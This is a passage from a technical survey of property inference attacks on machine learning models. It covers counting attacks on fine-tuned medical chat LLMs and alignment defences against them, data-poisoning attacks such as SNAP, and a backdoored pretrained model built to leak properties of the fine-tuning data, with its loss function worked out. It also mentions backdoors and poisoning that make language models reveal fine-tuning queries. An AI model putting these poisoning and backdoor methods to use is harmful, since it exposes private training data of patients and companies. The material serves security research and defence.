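3. She labels each output 1 if the patient is female, 0 if the patient is male, and N/A if the text does not make it clear. Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o for this.
4. She discards the unclear outputs, computes the share of women for each prompt, and averages these shares.

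If prompt j produces aⱼ outputs with label 1 and bⱼ with label 0, and there are k prompts, the estimate is

r̂ = (1/k) · [ a₁/(a₁ + b₁) + … + aₖ/(aₖ + bₖ) ]

Suppose the attacker uses two prompts and generates ten outputs from each. The first prompt gives five women, three men and two unclear cases, so the share of women among the clear cases is 5/8 = 0.625. The second gives three women, one man and six unclear cases, so the share is 3/4 = 0.75. The estimate is the average, 0.69. Pooling the twelve clear outputs would give 8/12 = 0.67. The formula gives both prompts equal weight, even though the second share is based on only four clear outputs.

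Discarding unclear outputs can bias the result. If half the patients are women, but 40% of women's messages reveal their gender and only 20% of men's do, two thirds of the clear messages will come from women. PropInfer largely avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from the training data before fine-tuning the models. A real hospital would have no reason to remove them, so an attacker's estimates might have larger errors than the benchmark suggests.

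### Word frequencies and shadow models

The second attack in PropInfer does not assume that the outputs mirror the training data. It only assumes that they change in a regular way as the share changes. The attacker fine-tunes shadow models and has each one write a large amount of text from the same prompts. For every word v, she computes

μᵥ = (number of outputs that contain v) / (number of outputs)

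She keeps the words whose frequencies best track the share and trains a regression model to predict the share from those frequencies. She then measures the same frequencies in the victim's outputs and uses the regression model to predict the victim's share.

This method requires the grey-box access described earlier, while counting needs only queries. The attacker must also know the instruction that accompanies each training example, and the female and male patients in her own conversations must write much like the victim's patients. Huang and colleagues used seven shares from 20% to 80%, with five or six shadow models for each, and generated about 100,000 outputs per prompt from each model. Fine-tuning took one and a half to three hours per model on two graphics processors, so fine-tuning 35 shadow models would take two to four and a half days, not including the time to generate text.

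### What the attacks recovered

The conversations came from ChatDoctor, a public dataset of medical questions and answers. For the gender test, Huang and colleagues built three training sets for each of three shares of women among the patients: 30%, 50% and 70%. Each set had 6,500 conversations. They fine-tuned three open models on these sets: Llama-1 and Llama-3 from Meta, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. All three have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

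They also fine-tuned each model in two formats. In the question-answering format, the training loss covers only the doctor's reply, with the patient's message as context. In the chat-completion format, it covers every word of the conversation, so the model learns to write the patient's part too. The table shows errors in percentage points, averaged over the three shares. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

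| Format | Pretrained model | Counting outputs | Word frequencies | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-completion | Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Chat-completion | Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | no answer |
| Chat-completion | Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Question-answering | Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Question-answering | Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | no answer |
| Question-answering | Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

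Counting was the better attack on chat-completion models and required far fewer resources. With Llama-3, 500 outputs were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. When the true share was 50%, the attack's average error on Llama-3 was 1.3 points. Someone would need to count about 900 randomly drawn training records to do as well. This figure is rough because it rests on three models, but it is well above the median of 269 that Suri and Evans found for their X-ray classifiers when the attack estimated a share.

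On question-answering models, estimating the share of women by counting them among generated patients was less accurate than always guessing 50%. Patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages, which these models have not learned to write, so the patients they invent largely reflect pretraining. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients Llama-1 invented were women. After fine-tuning on data with 30% women, the attack's estimate was still about 67%.

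Word frequencies partly revealed the share of women in the training data of question-answering models, although Pythia's error was barely lower than that of a guess. In chat-completion models, the most useful words were obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female", whose frequencies had correlations of 0.93 or more, in absolute value, with the share of women. In question-answering models, the correlations were weaker, and some of the most useful words, such as "cigarette" and "quit" for Llama-3, had no clear link to gender.

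The test design may also have helped this attack. The three shares tested were among the seven that the shadow models used, and the tree-based regression method tends to return values close to those in its training data. This may be why one of the errors was exactly zero.

In the question-answering format, the attack depended on knowing which pretrained model the victim had used. When the attacker built her shadow models on Llama-3 but the victim had used Llama-1, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, whether the true share was 30% or 70%. This was no better than always guessing 50%. In the chat-completion format, the mismatch made little difference.

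Huang and colleagues also adapted the older idea of comparing a model's performance on data with and without the property. They measured performance by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The perplexity attack did worse than the word-frequency attack for every model and format in the table, with average errors between 8 and 21 points.

### Medical conditions

In a second test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 conversations and estimated what share concerned each of three subjects. They used only counting, because suitable data for shadow models were hard to assemble. With Llama-3 in the chat-completion format, the error was 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of conversations), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for pregnancy and childbirth (10.6%). The errors for mental and digestive disorders also stayed below two points in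 the question-answering format, probably because doctors name the condition in their replies too.

Childbirth was the hardest to estimate for all three models. Llama-3 wrote about it in only 0.3% of outputs before fine-tuning, which Huang and colleagues suspect is a result of safety training on sensitive subjects. Some of the small errors are also weak evidence that the attack recovered anything from the fine-tuning data. Pythia's estimate for mental disorders was off by 1.8 or 1.9 points after fine-tuning, but it was already off by 1.8 before.

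### Training the model to show a false share

If an attacker reads the share from a model's outputs, the owner can defend against this by changing the outputs. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers a year later, tests this defense. The owner chooses a target share, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model further until its outputs match that share. This does not require the original training data, and it uses training methods that developers already use to make models helpful and safe.

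Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one output in a pair over the other. The owner first runs the counting attack on the model. If the outputs contain too few women, the owner chooses the output about a woman as the preferred one in each pair, and if they contain too many, the owner chooses the one about a man.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) repeats the count during training. The model writes a batch of outputs, 500 in the ChatDoctor experiments, and the owner computes the share of women r̂ in the batch. Let P be 1 for an output about a woman and 0 for one about a man, let r* be the target share and let ε be a small tolerance. Each output then earns the reward

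- P if r̂ < r* − ε
- 1 − P if r̂ > r* + ε
- 0 otherwise

If 30% of the patients in a batch are women and the target is 50%, outputs about women earn a reward of 1 and outputs about men earn 0, so later batches contain more women. Training stops when the share of women is within ε of the target, with ε set to three percentage points here.

Huang and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with two simpler defences. One discards training records until the shares are balanced, then fine-tunes on the rest. The other changes the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. The table gives average errors in percentage points for Llama-1 in the chat-completion format, again with true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%.

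| Defence | Counting: distance from the true share | Counting: distance from 50% | Word frequencies: distance from the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Balanced training data | 13.9 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| Changed temperature | 9.2 | 7.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 3.5 | 8.2 |

After either kind of alignment, counting gave an estimate close to 50% whatever the true share was. The word-frequency attack became less accurate but still did much better than a constant guess, which had an error of 13.3 points. Only balancing the training data made both attacks about as inaccurate as a constant guess without distorting the model's outputs, and this works only if the owner still has the data and is willing to retrain.

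The evidence that the defences barely reduce usefulness is weaker than it looks. On ChatDoctor, usefulness was measured by how closely the model's replies resembled those of real doctors. The score was 0.841 without a defence, 0.842 with DPO and 0.841 with GRPO. But a model with no ChatDoctor fine-tuning scored 0.846, so this measure could hardly have detected a loss of what fine-tuning had taught.

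A second dataset, MedCalc-Bench, tests medical calculations and measures usefulness better. Fine-tuning in the chat-completion format raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, from 17% to 37.4%. Accuracy was 36.8% after DPO and 37.0% after GRPO, compared with 34.9% for balanced data and 30.9% for a changed temperature. But MedCalc-Bench is a poor test of secrecy, because the counting attack was only slightly better than a constant guess even without a defense. The property was the use of a particular kidney-function equation, with true shares of 3%, 5% and 7%. The attack had an error of 1.0 percentage point, while always answering "5%" would have given an error of 1.3. Neither dataset therefore shows convincingly that alignment can hide a large leak with little loss of usefulness.

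### An attacker who knows about the defence

An attacker's obvious response to the defence is to build shadow models, align them in the same way, and learn what the share looks like after alignment. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but several of their results suggest it would recover some information about the property.

An attacker can weaken the defence by rewording the prompts, which requires no shadow models. The owner aligns the model using particular prompts, and the effect carries over only partly to others. On four new prompts, the average error of the counting attack was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 after GRPO and 11.7 after DPO. With a prompt that asked the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns in a consultation, the attack on the GRPO model was off by only 4.6 points.

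DPO also seems to overshoot an even split. Always estimating 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. The estimates after DPO missed 50% by an average of 4.3 points, so their average error could be at most 17.6 points. It was 17.4, so almost every miss was on the opposite side of 50% from the true share. If the training data had mostly male patients, the aligned model tended to write about slightly more women than men. An attacker who knew this could reverse the imbalance in the model's output to infer which sex was the majority in the training data.

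The word frequencies show a similar reversal. On the new prompts, the correlation between the share of women in the training data and the frequency of "his" was −0.93 without a defence and +0.54 after DPO. For "her", it stayed above 0.90 after both DPO and GRPO. An attacker could learn these new relationships by training shadow models and aligning them too. Attackers can also adapt to a defence that changes the temperature. In an earlier test by Huang and colleagues, a temperature of 0.5 made true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% look like 20%, 45% and 87%. The estimates stayed in the same order, so an attacker who knows the temperature can correct for it.

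Both attacks in these experiments use only the model's outputs, so the results do not show how well an attacker with the parameters would do. The defence also does not cover an organisation that publishes the text itself. *QuanText*, by Wang and colleagues, addresses that case.

### Tampering with language models

In all of these experiments, the attacker leaves training alone. No published attack appears to tamper with a generative language model to amplify a property of its whole training set. Known tampering attacks target individual records. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 poisoned examples to fine-tuning data collected from users. For one model, the share of other users' questions that they could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The earlier poisoning attacks they review also target single records. *Be Careful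 When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the publisher of a pretrained model can plant a backdoor that later reveals other people's fine-tuning queries.

An attacker who extracted enough records could count how many have the property, but Huang and colleagues warn that extracted records are usually not representative of the training set. For common properties of chat-completion models, tampering can improve the estimate only slightly, because counting the property in the model's outputs is already accurate to within a few percentage points. Tampering could help more with question-answering models, where counting fails, and with properties too rare to appear in a few thousand outputs.

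## Amplifying a property by adding data to the victim's training set

Classifiers usually leak much less about their training sets than generative models do, so an attacker has more to gain by tampering with them. The most direct way is data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies some of the training data. Earlier poisoning attacks were mostly meant to make models less accurate or to plant hidden behaviour in them. Chase and colleagues were the first to use poisoning to make a model leak more. In one of their examples, several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know whether the others' emails are negative in tone. It adds specially chosen emails to the pool, then queries the trained filter. Cryptographic methods that keep the companies' emails secret from one another during training cannot check that the emails are genuine.

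Chase and colleagues extend the distinguishing game by letting the adversary add training data. The trainer first draws an honest training set in which the share of examples with the property is either t₀ or a larger value, t₁. The adversary, who has not seen this data, then supplies a fraction p of the final training set (the poisoning rate). After training, she queries the model, sees only its predicted labels, and guesses which share the honest data had. She needs examples with and without the property from a similar population, and she must know the learning algorithm and the input features. Chase and colleagues consider this knowledge realistic because partners in a joint project have a right to know how their data will be processed.

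### How poisoned labels make predictions depend on the share

The attacker contributes only examples that have the property and gives them all the same label. In the spam example, she contributes emails with a negative tone and labels them all as spam. The filter will learn that such emails are usually spam if the other companies have few of them, but if they have many, their honest labels will outweigh hers.

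Suppose the training set has 1,000 emails and 100 of them come from the attacker, so p is 0.1. All of hers are negative and labeled "spam". Consider a type of negative email that is spam 37% of the time in the honest data. If 30% of the 900 honest emails are negative, there are 270 honest negative emails to the attacker's 100. She draws hers from the same population, so the ratio is the same for this type. Out of every 370 emails of this type, all 100 of hers and about 100 of the 270 honest ones are labeled "spam", which is 54%. If 70% of the honest emails are negative, the ratio is 630 to 100, and 100 + 233 = 333 out of every 730 are labeled "spam", or 46%.

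In general, let P be the probability that an example with the property has label 1 in the honest data, and let t be the honest share of the property. After poisoning, the probability becomes

P′ = p / (p + t(1 − p)) + [t(1 − p) / (p + t(1 − p))] · P

The term p / (p + t(1 − p)) is the attacker's share of all the training examples with the property, and it grows as t shrinks.

A filter that always predicts the more likely label will therefore call this email spam if t is 0.3 and legitimate if t is 0.7. Solving P′ = ½ for P shows that a single label can reveal the share only if P is between about 0.31 and 0.42. For either value of t, the filter labels an email with a P of 0.1 as legitimate and one with a P of 0.6 as spam.

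Chase and colleagues prove that this attack works against any learning algorithm that is close enough to optimal. An optimal classifier predicts the more likely label for every input, which minimizes its average error. The theorem assumes that, on any mixture of honest and poisoned data, the algorithm's error rate exceeds the optimum by at most ε, except with probability δ. It also requires enough borderline examples: more than a 2ε/τ share of the population must have the property and fall inside the range in which labels flip, after a safety margin τ is trimmed from both ends. The attacker then guesses correctly with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

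This condition is very strict. In the example above, τ has to be less than 0.048, because a larger margin would leave no range, so the required share is more than 42 times ε. If the filter's error rate were one percentage point above the optimum, over 42% of emails would have to be both negative and borderline, which is impossible when only 30% are negative. The theorem explains why the attack can work, but experiments are needed to show whether it works on real models.

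### Tests on census records and emails

A real attacker does not know P for any example, so she must estimate which examples are borderline. In Chase and colleagues' attack, she trains many models on her own data and keeps the examples on which between 30% and 70% of those models predict label 1. She then trains shadow models with her poisoned examples included, queries them on the borderline examples, and fits a linear classifier to their outputs. This classifier learns which queries are informative and predicts the victim's share from the outputs of the victim's model.

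The attacker also adapts her poisoned examples to the property, because a rare group is easier to outnumber than a common one. If the property is common, she adds examples that lack it. She gives her examples the less common label in the group, since this changes the data most.

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, using mainly logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In one, models learned from 1,000 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the other, they learned from 2,000 emails from the energy company Enron to detect spam. In the email task, the attacker tried to tell whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone, as judged by an automatic sentiment tool. In all the tests, the attack was more than 90% accurate with a poisoning rate of 9–10%.

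Chase and colleagues also ran the passive white-box attack of Ganju and colleagues on three properties of the census data. This attack reads the parameters of an unpoisoned model. The table compares the accuracies.

| Property | Candidate shares | Passive white-box attack | Labels only, no poisoning | Labels only, 3–5% poisoning | Labels only, 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | 5% or 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
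| Women | 40% or 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| Black people | 10% or 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% | 98% |

The random attribute is an extra yes-or-no column that Chase and colleagues filled in at random. It doesn't help an ordinary model predict income, and the passive attack inferred it little better than random guessing. With poisoning, it became the easiest property to infer. This is probably because only the attacker's records link the attribute to a label, so the weight the model gives it depends on how many honest records with the attribute dilute hers. Choosing a task unrelated to the secret property therefore doesn't protect against this attacker.

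The passive attack's high scores for women and Black people are less reliable because these tests share a flaw that Suri and Evans found in the original experiment, where the proportion of high earners could change along with the share of women. The poisoning attack could also have used the proportion of high earners, but it scored only 61% on women without poison, so the poison accounts for most of its success.

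Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. The passive attack used 1,000 shadow models, while the poisoning attack used 100 at the lower poisoning rates and 50 at 10%. Inferring the share of women took 161 seconds with poisoning, compared with 1,533 for the passive attack.

Too much poison weakens the attack, since a model trained only on the attacker's data would reveal nothing about anyone else's data. In the test on negative emails, the attack's accuracy started to fall before the poisoning rate reached 20%. It started to fall at around 30% in the test on a random attribute in the emails, where the candidate shares were 30% and 70%. The formula predicts a similar pattern for these shares. The range of examples whose labels flip is widest at a poisoning rate of 23%, and above 41%, every poisoned type of example gets the attacker's label whichever share is true.

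Poisoning also affects the model's performance on its intended task. As the poisoning rate rose to 20%, precision (the fraction of positive predictions that are correct) slowly fell and recall (the fraction of actual positives that the model finds) tended to rise, because the poisoned model predicts label 1 more often. In the census tests, the attack needed a poisoning rate of only 4–5% to reach 90% accuracy, so the attacker could keep the damage small. Chase and colleagues claim only that the attack is hard to notice from the model's behaviour. Someone who inspects the training data might still spot the poisoned records.

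Larger networks were harder to attack. On census models trained on 1,000 records, the attack was 100% accurate against a network with one hidden layer and 81% accurate against one with five. Its accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92% with 10,000 records and more shadow models. Membership inference shows the opposite pattern, because it works best on models that memorise their training records. The poisoning attack relies on the model learning the average label for each type of example, and a model that memorises individual records follows those averages less closely.

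### Reading the shift in the scores

The attack of Chase and colleagues can use only examples whose labels flip, and it usually needs hundreds of shadow models to find them. Chaudhari and colleagues designed an attack called SNAP that uses the model's scores instead of its labels. Poisoning moves the score of nearly every example with the property, including those far from the decision boundary. The attack has four steps.

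1. The attacker collects examples that have the property and the label most common among such examples. She changes their labels to the less common one and contributes them to the training set.
2. She trains up to four shadow models for each candidate share, with the poisoned examples included.
3. She queries the shadow models on other examples with the property and the common label. She fits one bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the results for each candidate share and sets a threshold T between the two curves.
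4. She queries the victim's model on similar examples. If most of the results are above T, she guesses the smaller share, and otherwise the larger one.

The results in steps 3 and 4 are logits. If the model gives the less common label a score of y, the logit is φ = log(y / (1 − y)), which is zero when y is 0.5 and negative when y is smaller. Let π be the fraction of honest examples with the property that have the common label. Chaudhari and colleagues show that poisoning changes the logit from φ to

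φ′ = log( r + e^φ · (1 + r) ), where r = p / (π(1 − p)t)

Here r is the number of poisoned examples for every honest example that has both the property and the common label. As in the earlier attack, r grows as t shrinks. The derivation assumes that the model's scores match the true probabilities in its training data. An exact count would give r + e^φ inside the logarithm, but the difference is small for examples that clearly belong to the common class.

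One of their tests used Adult, another set of US census records with the same income task. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the attacker had to tell whether women in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the training set. Suppose 90% of the women in sales earn less than $50,000, so π is 0.9. Then r is 0.45 if the true share is 1% and 0.13 if it is 3.5%. The table applies the formula to two women, one to whom an unpoisoned model would give a 5% chance of a high income and one to whom it would give 10%.

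| | Logit without poisoning | Logit if the share is 3.5% | Logit if the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a 5% chance | −2.94 | −1.68 | −0.65 |
| Woman with a 10% chance | −2.20 | −1.38 | −0.50 |
| Difference between the two | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Poisoning raises both women's logits, especially when the share is smaller. It also brings their logits closer together, so the logits for each candidate share form a narrower curve. Both effects make the curves easier to separate. When the curves are about equally wide, the best threshold is halfway between their means, T = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2. For these two women, it would be about −1.05.

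SNAP needs few shadow models because each one supplies a logit for every query, and the attacker estimates only two means and two widths. Once the poisoning rate is high enough to separate the curves, one shadow model per share can be enough.

SNAP also has a label-only version, in which the attacker has to choose a poisoning rate that pushes most logits above zero if the smaller share is true but leaves them below zero if the larger one is. For the woman with a 5% chance, the formula gives a range of about 0.8% to 2.8%. Chaudhari and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.23% for this property and reached 98% accuracy. With too much poison, the predicted labels change in both cases and accuracy falls again. The version that reads scores is much less sensitive to the exact rate.

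### How well SNAP works

At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the test on women in sales was right 96% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 18 properties in four datasets. For properties present in 1% to 10% of the data, a poisoning rate of 0.6% gave at least 90% accuracy. More common properties needed a rate of about 5%, because the attacker has more clean examples to outweigh.

The attacker can poison less data by targeting a smaller group within the larger one. In a test of whether white men made up 15% or 30% of the training set, poisoning only those who had never married cut the required poisoning rate from 5% to 1%. This assumes that about the same proportion of white men have never married in both cases. If that proportion differs between the victim's data and the attacker's own, she will misjudge the share of white men.

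For existence tests, Chaudhari and colleagues used three rare groups: people born in Germany, workers in protective services and people of Cuban origin. The attacker had to tell whether the group was absent or made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of the training set. Adding eight poisoned examples raised accuracy from between 29% and 62% to at least 95% for all three groups. Eight are enough because there are also few honest examples of the group. In a training set of 20,000, for instance, 0.05% is ten people. If the group is absent, the model's only training examples of it are the attacker's eight.

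These groups correspond to values in a column of the data, such as country of birth, which a model can easily learn to use. Recognising one man's face in photographs is harder, and Chaudhari and colleagues did not run existence tests on images, but they did test SNAP on smile detectors for more common properties. With 5% poisoning, SNAP distinguished training sets with 30% men from those with 70% every time, while the attack of Chase and colleagues was 92% accurate. Without poisoning, SNAP's accuracy was 47% and the earlier attack's was 73%, so SNAP's simple threshold is of little use on an unpoisoned model. SNAP was also less accurate for the share of people wearing earrings, at 73% with 5% poisoning and 79% with 10%.

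### Comparing the two attacks

In a direct comparison on census data, SNAP distinguished training sets with 30% women from those with 50% with 91% accuracy at a poisoning rate of 3%. Chase and colleagues' earlier attack reached 57%. SNAP was also 56.5 times as fast, taking 13.6 seconds rather than 768.2.

SNAP was faster because it used four shadow models per share, while the earlier attack used 500. The gap in accuracy is harder to interpret because Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for women at the same poisoning rate, although with candidate shares of 40% and 60%. The code for their attack was not public, so Chaudhari and colleagues wrote their own version with help from the original team. Neither paper explains the difference. SNAP also had an advantage in this comparison because it used the model's scores, and the earlier attack used only labels.

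A fairer comparison restricts both attacks to labels. The table gives the results, with poisoning rates that Chaudhari and colleagues chose to suit SNAP.

| Property | Candidate shares | Poisoning rate | SNAP | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 10% or 25% | 3.7% | 100% | 97% |
| Women | 30% or 50% | 4.5% | 98% | 70% |
| Private-sector workers | 20% or 40% | 1.1% | 94% | 56% |
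| White men | 15% or 30% | 5.7% | 95% | 65% |

SNAP was more accurate than the earlier attack in all four tests, but only slightly when inferring the share of Black people. At least part of its advantage comes from poisoning smaller groups within the larger ones, which it did in every test. The earlier attack might also become more accurate by doing this.

Both papers report that overfitting makes it harder to infer the property from a poisoned model. SNAP's accuracy was at least 17 percentage points lower on a six-layer network than on a two-layer one. Both also report that poisoning does limited damage to the model's performance. SNAP reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 8% for common properties and hardly at all at the low poisoning rates needed for rarer ones.

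Differential privacy offered little protection. With a weak privacy parameter of 8, SNAP was right 100% of the time about the share of Black people and 95% of the time about the share of white men. With a much stricter parameter of 1, SNAP's accuracy was still 98% for Black people but fell to 75% for white men. At that setting, the model's F1 score on white men was only 0.07, so it was almost useless for them.

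### Estimating the share directly

SNAP is fast enough that an attacker can also estimate a share by binary search, without starting from two candidate values. She first guesses 50%, trains two shadow models on data with that share, and compares their logits with those of the victim's model. If at least 95% of the shadow models' logits fall within the range of the victim's, she accepts the guess. Otherwise, she uses the direction of the mismatch to determine whether the true share is higher or lower, then tries the middle of the remaining interval. Chaudhari and colleagues stopped the search after six guesses, so it needed at most twelve shadow models. The table shows the average estimates.

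| Property | True share | Estimate without poisoning | Estimate with 1% poisoning | Estimate with 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Women in sales | 3.9% | 24.9% | 4.3% | – |
| People with a bachelor's degree | 10.0% | 58.3% | 10.4% | – |
| Black people | 10.2% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| Private-sector workers | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
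| White men | 43.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 45.0% |
| Women | 52.1% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The results for shares of around 10% or less are convincing, because the search has to move a long way from 50% to reach them. The results for larger shares are weaker evidence, because an estimate of exactly 50.0%, as for women at the highest poisoning rate, may only mean that the search accepted its first guess. This probably also happened for private-sector workers, where the estimate stayed at 50.0% until the poisoning rate reached 5%. The search's six halvings narrow the share only to an interval of about 1.6 percentage points, although Chaudhari and colleagues describe a precision of 0.1 points.

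### Later work on poisoning and leakage

SNAP relies on changing a model's predictions for one group, and some groups are harder to influence than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work on ten groups in the Adult data, in which the loss of accuracy caused by poisoning differed by as much as 44% between groups. It also finds that the effectiveness of the strongest attacks depends heavily on how much worse a model that misclassifies the group fits the data than a clean model. An attacker who picks a resistant group would need more poison than the average results suggest. But when Chaudhari and colleagues tested 15 combinations of attributes in the same data, each with candidate shares of 10% and 25%, SNAP's accuracy was above 93% for all of them at a 5% poisoning rate. They did not run this test on rare groups.

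Poisoning can also help an attacker in federated learning. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which one participant poisons the shared model to find out whether and when a property appears in the others' data. This participant sees the model repeatedly during training, so she can track changes she would miss if she saw only the finished model. According to the survey, this kind of attack is weaker when the training data changes, because the property's appearance is then harder to predict.

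Few papers have followed up directly on these two attacks. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, surveyed research on attacks that strengthen one another and found five papers in which poisoning assists property inference, including these two. They point out that one party can poison the data and another can query the model. For instance, a company that sells training data could poison it and then sell the resulting advantage to a customer's competitor.

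Duddu and colleagues suggest that poisoning works partly by adding unusual records, which models tend to memorise. This explanation fits poorly with the experiments above, in which overfitted networks leaked less. Their other explanation, that poisoning makes models trained on different shares of the property behave less alike, is closer to the predictions of the two formulas. They acknowledge that their framework identifies correlations, not causes.

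Most other recent work on poisoning concerns individual records. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a language model more likely to reveal a chosen secret from its training data. With poisoned data alone, the attacker recovered 86% of the targeted secrets while preserving the model's overall quality.

An attacker can also strengthen property inference without touching the training set. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* does this with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. The amount of change needed to cause an error gives the attacker extra information about the model. For one image classifier, this raised the accuracy of property inference from 89% to 96%. The passive attack was already strong in this case, so the result does not show that adversarial examples can replace poisoning when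 a passive attack fails.

Poisoning requires the attacker to choose the property before training begins and to get her examples past whoever collects the data. She cannot switch to another property later, unless it concerns a smaller group within the one she poisoned. She also cannot poison the data of an organisation that trains only on its own records, although Tian and colleagues show that an attacker who supplies the pretrained model does not need to.

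## How a manipulated pretrained model records a property of the fine-tuning data

A company that builds a smile detector on a downloaded model has to trust whoever trained that model. Tian and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this trust without seeing or changing any of the company's photographs. She trains an image model to respond unusually to one target property, such as a particular man's face, and publishes the model. When the company trains its detector, certain weights in the newly trained layers change only if the man appears in any of the training photographs. The attacker then examines the finished detector for signs of that change.

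She needs her own photographs of the man, and she needs to know which layers the company will leave unchanged, because the weights that record the property are in the first layer the company trains. Tian and colleagues argue that she can usually guess, because developers tend to retrain only the last layers, and designers group the layers of large models into blocks that are awkward to split. A ResNet, a common kind of image model, can have more than a hundred layers but has only four main blocks, so there are few places to divide it. Finding the downstream models may also be easy. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* points out that developers often name the pretrained model they started from.

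### Why a zero activation leaves a weight unchanged

Call the frozen part of the model f. It turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, called activations. The company's first trainable layer multiplies these by its weights W, adds a bias b and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. The remaining layers, h, turn the result into a score. The whole downstream model is therefore

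score = h( φ( W · f(x) + b ) )

Output i of the first trainable layer, before φ, is

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁a₁ + Wᵢ₂a₂ + … + bᵢ

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss l (the model's error on a photograph) changes with that weight. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, where it is multiplied by aⱼ, so the chain rule gives

∂l/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂l/∂zᵢ) · aⱼ

In the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, each step subtracts this gradient, times a small learning rate η, from the weight. If aⱼ is zero for a photograph, the gradient is also zero and the photograph does not change Wᵢⱼ, whatever its label is and whatever the other layers do. If aⱼ is zero for every photograph in the training set, Wᵢⱼ keeps exactly its starting value, however many times the company goes through the data. The other weights and the biases train normally, so the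 detector still learns to recognise smiles.

The attacker picks a few activations, called the secreting activations, and trains f to keep them at zero except on examples with the target property. The weights that multiply them are the secreting parameters. In one experiment, the attacker used 16 of 1,280 activations. In the others, the first trainable layer was convolutional, so the attacker used an entire channel out of 256. The derivation still works there because each secreting parameter's gradient is a sum of terms that all contain a value from that channel.

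The attacker doesn't need to know the company's task or labels when she trains f, because the derivation doesn't depend on them. But it assumes that f stays frozen, since training f's layers could make the secreting activations drift away from zero.

### The loss that trains the upstream model

The attacker trains the upstream model on a sum of two losses:

l = l_normal + l_t

The first, l_normal, is the ordinary loss for the model's advertised task, such as recognising objects. It keeps the model good enough for people to want it. The second, l_t, plants the response to the target property. Let s be the overall size of the secreting activations for an example, and let o be the overall size of the other activations, each measured by a norm such as the square root of the sum of squares. Then

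- l_t = α · s if the example lacks the property
- l_t = β · max(λ · o − s, 0) if the example has it

The first case penalises any secreting activation on an example without the property, which pushes s towards zero. The second case penalises secreting activations that are too small on an example with the property, and applies only when s is less than λ times o. The constants α and β weight the two cases relative to the ordinary loss. Tian and colleagues set both constants to 1, and set λ to 5 for one task and 10 for the other two.

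Suppose λ is 5 and the other activations have a size of 3 for a photograph of the man. If the secreting activations have a size of 12, the penalty is 15 − 12 = 3, and it falls to zero when they reach 15. For a photograph of someone else, if the secreting activations have a size of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. The attacker could also reduce the penalty for the man's photograph by shrinking the other activations, but the advertised task depends on them, so l_normal counteracts this.

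These settings can require very large secreting activations, because a small group has to outweigh a much larger one. With 16 secreting activations, 1,264 others, λ = 5 and the square-root norm, each secreting activation would have to be about 44 times as large as a typical activation among the others. The gradient is proportional to the activation, so a single photograph of the man can move the secreting parameters much further than an ordinary photograph moves an ordinary weight. This helps explain why the attack needs so few of them.

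### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a smile detector has one secreting activation, a, which a single weight, w, connects directly to the output. The score for "smiling" is σ(wa + r), where r is the contribution of everything else and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With the usual loss for such a model, the gradient for w is (score − label) · a, where the label is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise.

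Suppose the company trains on 10,000 photographs, one at a time, with a learning rate of 0.01. The weight starts at 0.020. Five of the photographs show the man, and he is smiling in all five. The activation is 4 on those five and 0 on the other 9,995. To keep the arithmetic simple, let r be 0 whenever the man appears.

| Photograph of the man | Score before the update | Gradient | Weight after the update |
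|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | −1.92 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.539 | −1.84 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.557 | −1.77 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.575 | −1.70 | 0.092 |
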